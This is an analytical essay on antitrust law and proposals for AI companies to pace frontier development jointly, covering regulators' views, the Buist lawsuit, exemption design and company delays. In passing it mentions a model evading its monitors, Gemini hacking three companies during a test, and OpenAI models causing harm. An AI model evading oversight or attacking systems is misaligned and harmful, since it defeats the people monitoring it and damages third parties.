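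In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new ones. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asked them to presume that genuine joint ventures in AI research help competition if the ventures stay within reasonable limits, such as research and testing. Such a presumption would make joint safety work less risky, but would not help companies that wanted to slow down together.

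### The request for an exemption

In September Amodei asked the government to mediate between companies or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would let companies adopt a limit, not just discuss one as the waiver would.

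Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would be building a barrier against competition (quoted in Mondaq). His objection is strongest when the same companies both write rules for their rivals and get permission to cooperate with each other. But he does not oppose all guidance. As a commissioner in 2024, he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

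Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He mentioned the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a possible model. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law already permits legitimate work on safety and security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor under Biden, argued that existing laws cover dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI.

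Officials from both parties agree on this, which is good evidence that companies can share threat data and test methods without an exemption. But such sharing does not solve Amodei's problem, that a company slowing down alone loses ground. Enforcers also have a reason to dislike exemptions, which would reduce their freedom to act.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against a loss of competition. If so, new guidelines could clarify the rules for tests and threat data but could not make a joint slowdown legal. The chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts it quoted.

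Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a "ruse". Writing in the Washington Monthly, they proposed a way to structure safety talks without an exemption until Washington has better leadership. Mondaq advises companies holding such talks to define the subject narrowly, leave out commercially sensitive information, and make their own decisions separately afterwards. For example, companies could meet to discuss how a model evaded its monitors, with a written agenda and a lawyer in the room, and agree not to mention release dates. They would learn about the danger but not whether their rivals planned to wait.

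### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying US subscribers, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

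Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down for safety, but think Amodei's plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. In their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not decide among themselves that "competition is too dangerous". This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

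Much of the evidence is public. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably to Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the July statement by AI companies' employees. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust*, problem, published a longer account of the case. ChatGPT wrote it, so it needs checking against the court's records. It lists three further pieces of evidence:

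- The complaint alleges that the companies had a working group from July.
- OpenAI reportedly asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal.
- OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, reportedly said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety coordination for several weeks.

If these private contacts happened as reported, they are stronger evidence than the public posts. But the companies could have been discussing tests or incident reports, which would probably be legal.

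To get past the early stages, the plaintiffs must show more than similar behaviour by the companies. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible. The replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave to Amodei contain no common limit, which supports the companies' defence. OpenAI's statement that it paused some training in September without knowing its rivals' standards also supports it, although OpenAI said this after the lawsuit had given it a reason to stress its independence.

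The customers would also have to prove a loss to collect damages, which was hard six days after the essay. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes that even harder. Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks might have held back a better version of Claude, but the customers would need to show that Anthropic had agreed on the delay with its rivals.

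SpaceXAI seems to have been less involved in the alleged working group than the other companies. It tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the customers opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement, and the case was still only a proposed class action.

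If the case continues, the customers' lawyers could demand internal messages about release dates and computing power. Those messages might reveal much more than public statements do about whether the companies wanted safety or relief from competition. Companies may also avoid even lawful talks if they think they could have to hand over such messages.

The developers also face a lawsuit that seeks to stop their work on advanced AI. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 12 November nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze that work at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. If the court ordered a freeze, the companies could obey it without making an agreement with one another.

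### Limits set by government

A law that limited AI development would remove most of the antitrust problem for the same reason, since each company would be obeying the law whatever its rivals did. The legal limits that Amodei proposed in November therefore carry much less antitrust risk for the companies than the joint limits he outlined in September. OpenAI's proposal for common limits agreed among developers still carries that risk.

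Companies may also lobby for such a law together, even if they hope it will hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in 1961 in *Noerr*, in which truckers sued railroads that had campaigned for laws restricting trucking. Antitrust law can therefore stop Anthropic and OpenAI from agreeing on a limit to how fast they develop AI, but it offers little protection against regulatory capture if they persuade Congress to impose a limit that favours them.

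Informal government approval protects companies much less than a law does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of raising petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House accord raises little antitrust concern as long as its signatories discuss internal controls and audits. If they began discussing release dates at their regular meetings, President Trump's signature would not protect them.

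### Writing an exemption that does not protect incumbents

The Law Reform Institute has drafted an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. Under the draft, the DOJ and FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The exemption clearly covers warnings about dangerous behaviour, but it may not cover a joint pause. Felstead proposed amending the 1993 research act to allow companies to limit output in response to a specific danger, as long as the process is open, temporary and subject to review.

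An antitrust exemption could avoid protecting incumbents by covering only the limits that companies place on their own models. If three leading developers agreed to a 90-day wait, a challenger that had not signed could narrow the gap. But if the exemption also let the three ask cloud companies to refuse service to anyone who did not sign, it would shield them from the challenger.

Leaving outsiders free makes the agreement less effective for safety, because Meta or another close rival could refuse to sign and continue at full speed. Only a law could bind a company that refused. An exemption is therefore most useful if every developer near the frontier wants to slow down but fears a lawsuit, and much less useful if one of them wants to race.

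The leaders could also abuse an exemption by choosing a test that suited them or by keeping the limit after the danger had passed. Congress could require an agency with technical expertise to confirm the danger, and make the limit expire after 90 days unless the agency renewed it. Publishing the terms would let smaller developers and customers object. Customers would still wait longer for better models while the companies went on selling the old ones, but the expiry date would limit the delay.

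Before Congress acts, companies could test such an agreement by asking the DOJ for a business review letter, in which the department gives its view of a specific plan. A favourable letter would not stop customers or states from suing, although a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive. To apply, the companies would have to write down the limit, what triggers it and when it ends, none of which Amodei specified in September.

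## What the companies have given up and gained

No frontier developers had announced a joint limit by early December 2026, so any slowing since September has come from companies acting alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back some of their most capable models. Each has also released stronger models since Amodei's first essay, and Anthropic has completed the largest stock-market listing on record.

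### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic now expects to start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its internal systems. Dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the second group is about 2% of the workforce, though probably a larger share of the people who build models.

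Amodei said no security incident had forced the delay. But a company with 18,000 faults to fix also has selfish reasons to secure its systems before it trains a more valuable model.

The delay was also older than the headlines suggested. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software developer who uses Claude and distrusts Anthropic's motives, pointed out that the company had disclosed it to investors on 26 October. Anthropic wrote then that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The delay was probably real, since Anthropic reported it in a securities filing. But Amodei's essay of 30 November announced no sacrifice beyond the one investors already knew about.

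Anthropic's 14-day wait may do little to hold back dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the wait would postpone them by a median of two to three days, though he thought this figure slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. If Anthropic applied the wait to every new model while AI took over AI research, Lifland estimated that it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland wants a much longer halt, but he called the 14-day wait "non-negligible".

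The commercial cost is harder to estimate, because a model that starts training in January will not earn anything for months. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so a late model can be expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If the next model would raise sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion at that rate. The company could easily afford that, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It would lose more if customers left for a rival whose model arrived first.

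Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures can catch up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quoted Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". Tech Trenches said the pause covers only some newer models, until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

Customers have seen little sign of a slowdown so far. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay. Seven weeks later it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are versions of the same model, though only vetted organisations can use Mythos.

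Anthropic probably lost more from an earlier delay. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back the first Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was judging his own company's sacrifice, but four months is a long delay in an industry whose leaders are often only a few months apart.

Holding back a finished model can also protect its developer, because rivals cannot learn from a model they cannot use. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. It concluded that release delays would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. Holding back a Claude model would also hinder American challengers that learn from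 Claude. Delaying a release is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than delaying training.

### OpenAI's pauses and the other developers

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed its other development and stopped work on its next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so customers waited at most about two months for a stronger model.

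These pauses are weaker evidence of OpenAI's motives than the training delay is of Anthropic's. Releasing more models without repairs could have led to lawsuits and further break-ins, so a company that cared only about its profits might have stopped too. The pauses do show that a leading developer can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals, as David Sacks had argued.

OpenAI cited its safety work when it postponed its stock-market listing, but Yeni Şafak reported that the company also wanted to see how investors received Anthropic. If so, OpenAI may have gained useful information by waiting.

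Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have delayed any model for the sake of pacing. Musk has endorsed pacing, but SpaceXAI has not visibly given anything up for it. Zuckerberg rejected pacing and said Meta would carry on, which it has. In late October Meta and Google were both looking for new money to build data centres. Google disclosed in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May.

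### What Anthropic told investors

On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. It filed the full version on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. The sale raised $81 billion, and the company's market value reached $2 trillion on the first day.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported the company's warning that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, which bears directly on pacing. Anthropic also warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are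 weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere.

Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. That was slightly too strong, because the same filing disclosed the delay in pretraining. He also concluded that Anthropic's main business plan was to have AI build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if the plan failed. This matters for judging Amodei's proposals, because if the company's growth depends on recursive self-improvement, a legal limit on that practice would restrain Anthropic's business as well as its competitors'.

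Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that, according to an amended filing of 2 November, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September. Engineers each added, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, though code volume exaggerates gains in productivity. Anthropic expected to reach "imminently" the threshold in its safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. The company admitted that its measurements lag behind events, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

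Three days later METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing again to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The threshold did not trigger the training delay, which Anthropic had disclosed two weeks earlier.

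The filings also show how much pressure Anthropic is under to keep selling. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. A slowdown that stopped sales from growing would therefore hurt Anthropic much more than a six-week delay. Shareholders could not easily overrule Amodei if he chose to slow down, because he and his six co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

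### What the share price can show

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, after Amodei published his second essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relayed the figures from Reuters. The rise was worth roughly $95 billion and suggests that investors did not expect the delay or the proposed law to seriously harm the company.

Other events could explain the rise. Tech Trenches acknowledged that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at that day's close, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. The price was also volatile. It had briefly fallen below the $83 offering price, and even after the rise the company was worth about a third less than on its first day of trading.

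A rise in Anthropic's share price would fit both explanations, even if it had no other cause. Investors might expect a pacing law to hold back Anthropic's challengers, or they might expect safer models and fewer lawsuits. The share prices of smaller developers would help distinguish the two, because a law that protected Anthropic should raise its price and lower theirs, whereas one that made AI more trustworthy might raise both.

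### The predictions against the record

Both explanations can be true of the same company, or even the same rule. A legal waiting period could delay Anthropic's most dangerous work and also keep a close challenger from catching up. Each verdict below therefore shows which explanation makes an observation more likely, without ruling out the other.

| Question | Record up to early December 2026 | Favours |
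|---|---|---|
| Do the proposers bear costs before their rivals? | Anthropic delayed training and adopted a 14-day wait, at modest cost; OpenAI paused after its own models caused harm | Coordination, weakly |
| Do they ask for exemptions for small firms? | Anthropic does; the treatment of close challengers is unclear | Coordination for small firms, neither for close challengers |
| Do they seek protection from liability? | Amodei opposes it | Coordination |
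| Do they seek protection from stricter state laws? | Anthropic promoted a bill that would have provided it, then Amodei opposed most of it | Protection in October, coordination in November |
| Do they seek limits on open-weight models? | Amodei opposes a ban but wants compulsory tests and tighter controls on Chinese developers | Both |
| Do auditors publish unwelcome findings? | METR did, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence | Coordination, weakly |

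Smaller developers object mainly to an industry-wide freeze, which has not happened. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that the company with the strongest model would dominate the market in such a freeze, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. Anthropic's delay applies only to Anthropic, so it gives Bellamy's institute a little more time to catch up.

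A law could affect the institute very differently if the institute were large enough to be covered, because making every developer wait would preserve Anthropic's lead. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, feared that challengers locked out of a market would have to sell to an incumbent or close. Exempting much smaller firms does not address that concern.

Amodei's position on liability is harder to explain as self-protection. He wrote in November that obeying an AI safety law should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would probably ask for the opposite, since Anthropic would benefit greatly from a rule that made passing an audit a complete defence. But he gives up nothing by stating this position until there is a bill that tests it.

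Anthropic's private proposals on state law were weaker than Amodei's public ones. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress, and the text became public three days later. According to Tech Trenches, under the draft only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to stop a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said the overridden rules included parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had supported.

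Soon afterwards, a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would change the wording on state laws. Amodei's November essay, quoted in thezvi, asked for a federal law that was "primarily" a floor and left states free to go further "in most areas". Those qualifications leave room for some federal override. The change is still large, but because Anthropic made it after the draft had leaked and drawn criticism, public pressure may explain it better than coordination or regulatory capture.

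Overriding state rules would have helped every large developer, including Meta and SpaceXAI, so the October draft is poor evidence that Anthropic mainly wanted to raise its rivals' costs.

Lobbying records add little to the leaked text, because federal reports list how much a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, but not the changes it asked for. Anthropic's donations to Public First Action show that it was trying hard to influence policy, but not what it wanted. Its influence over the administration is also limited. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reported that the Defense Department had barred it as a supplier after it refused to lift restrictions on military uses of its models. Anthropic warned investors that its views on regulation could bring "political backlash". It would therefore find it difficult to capture federal regulators, though it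 might still persuade Congress.

Competition from open-weight models is Anthropic's strongest commercial reason to want protection. According to Yeni Şafak, these models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, up from 13% in April, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September.

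Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models, but in November he backed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which aim to restrain China's AI industry. The bills could weaken several of the cheapest alternatives to Claude, but they could also preserve the American lead that he thinks a slowdown depends on. His support for them therefore fits regulatory capture and coordination equally well.

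METR's finding that Anthropic had understated its acceleration is only weak evidence of coordination, because the finding also supported Amodei's case for pacing. OpenAI has not yet faced an unwelcome report from Apollo, whose agreement with the company was less than three weeks old in early December.
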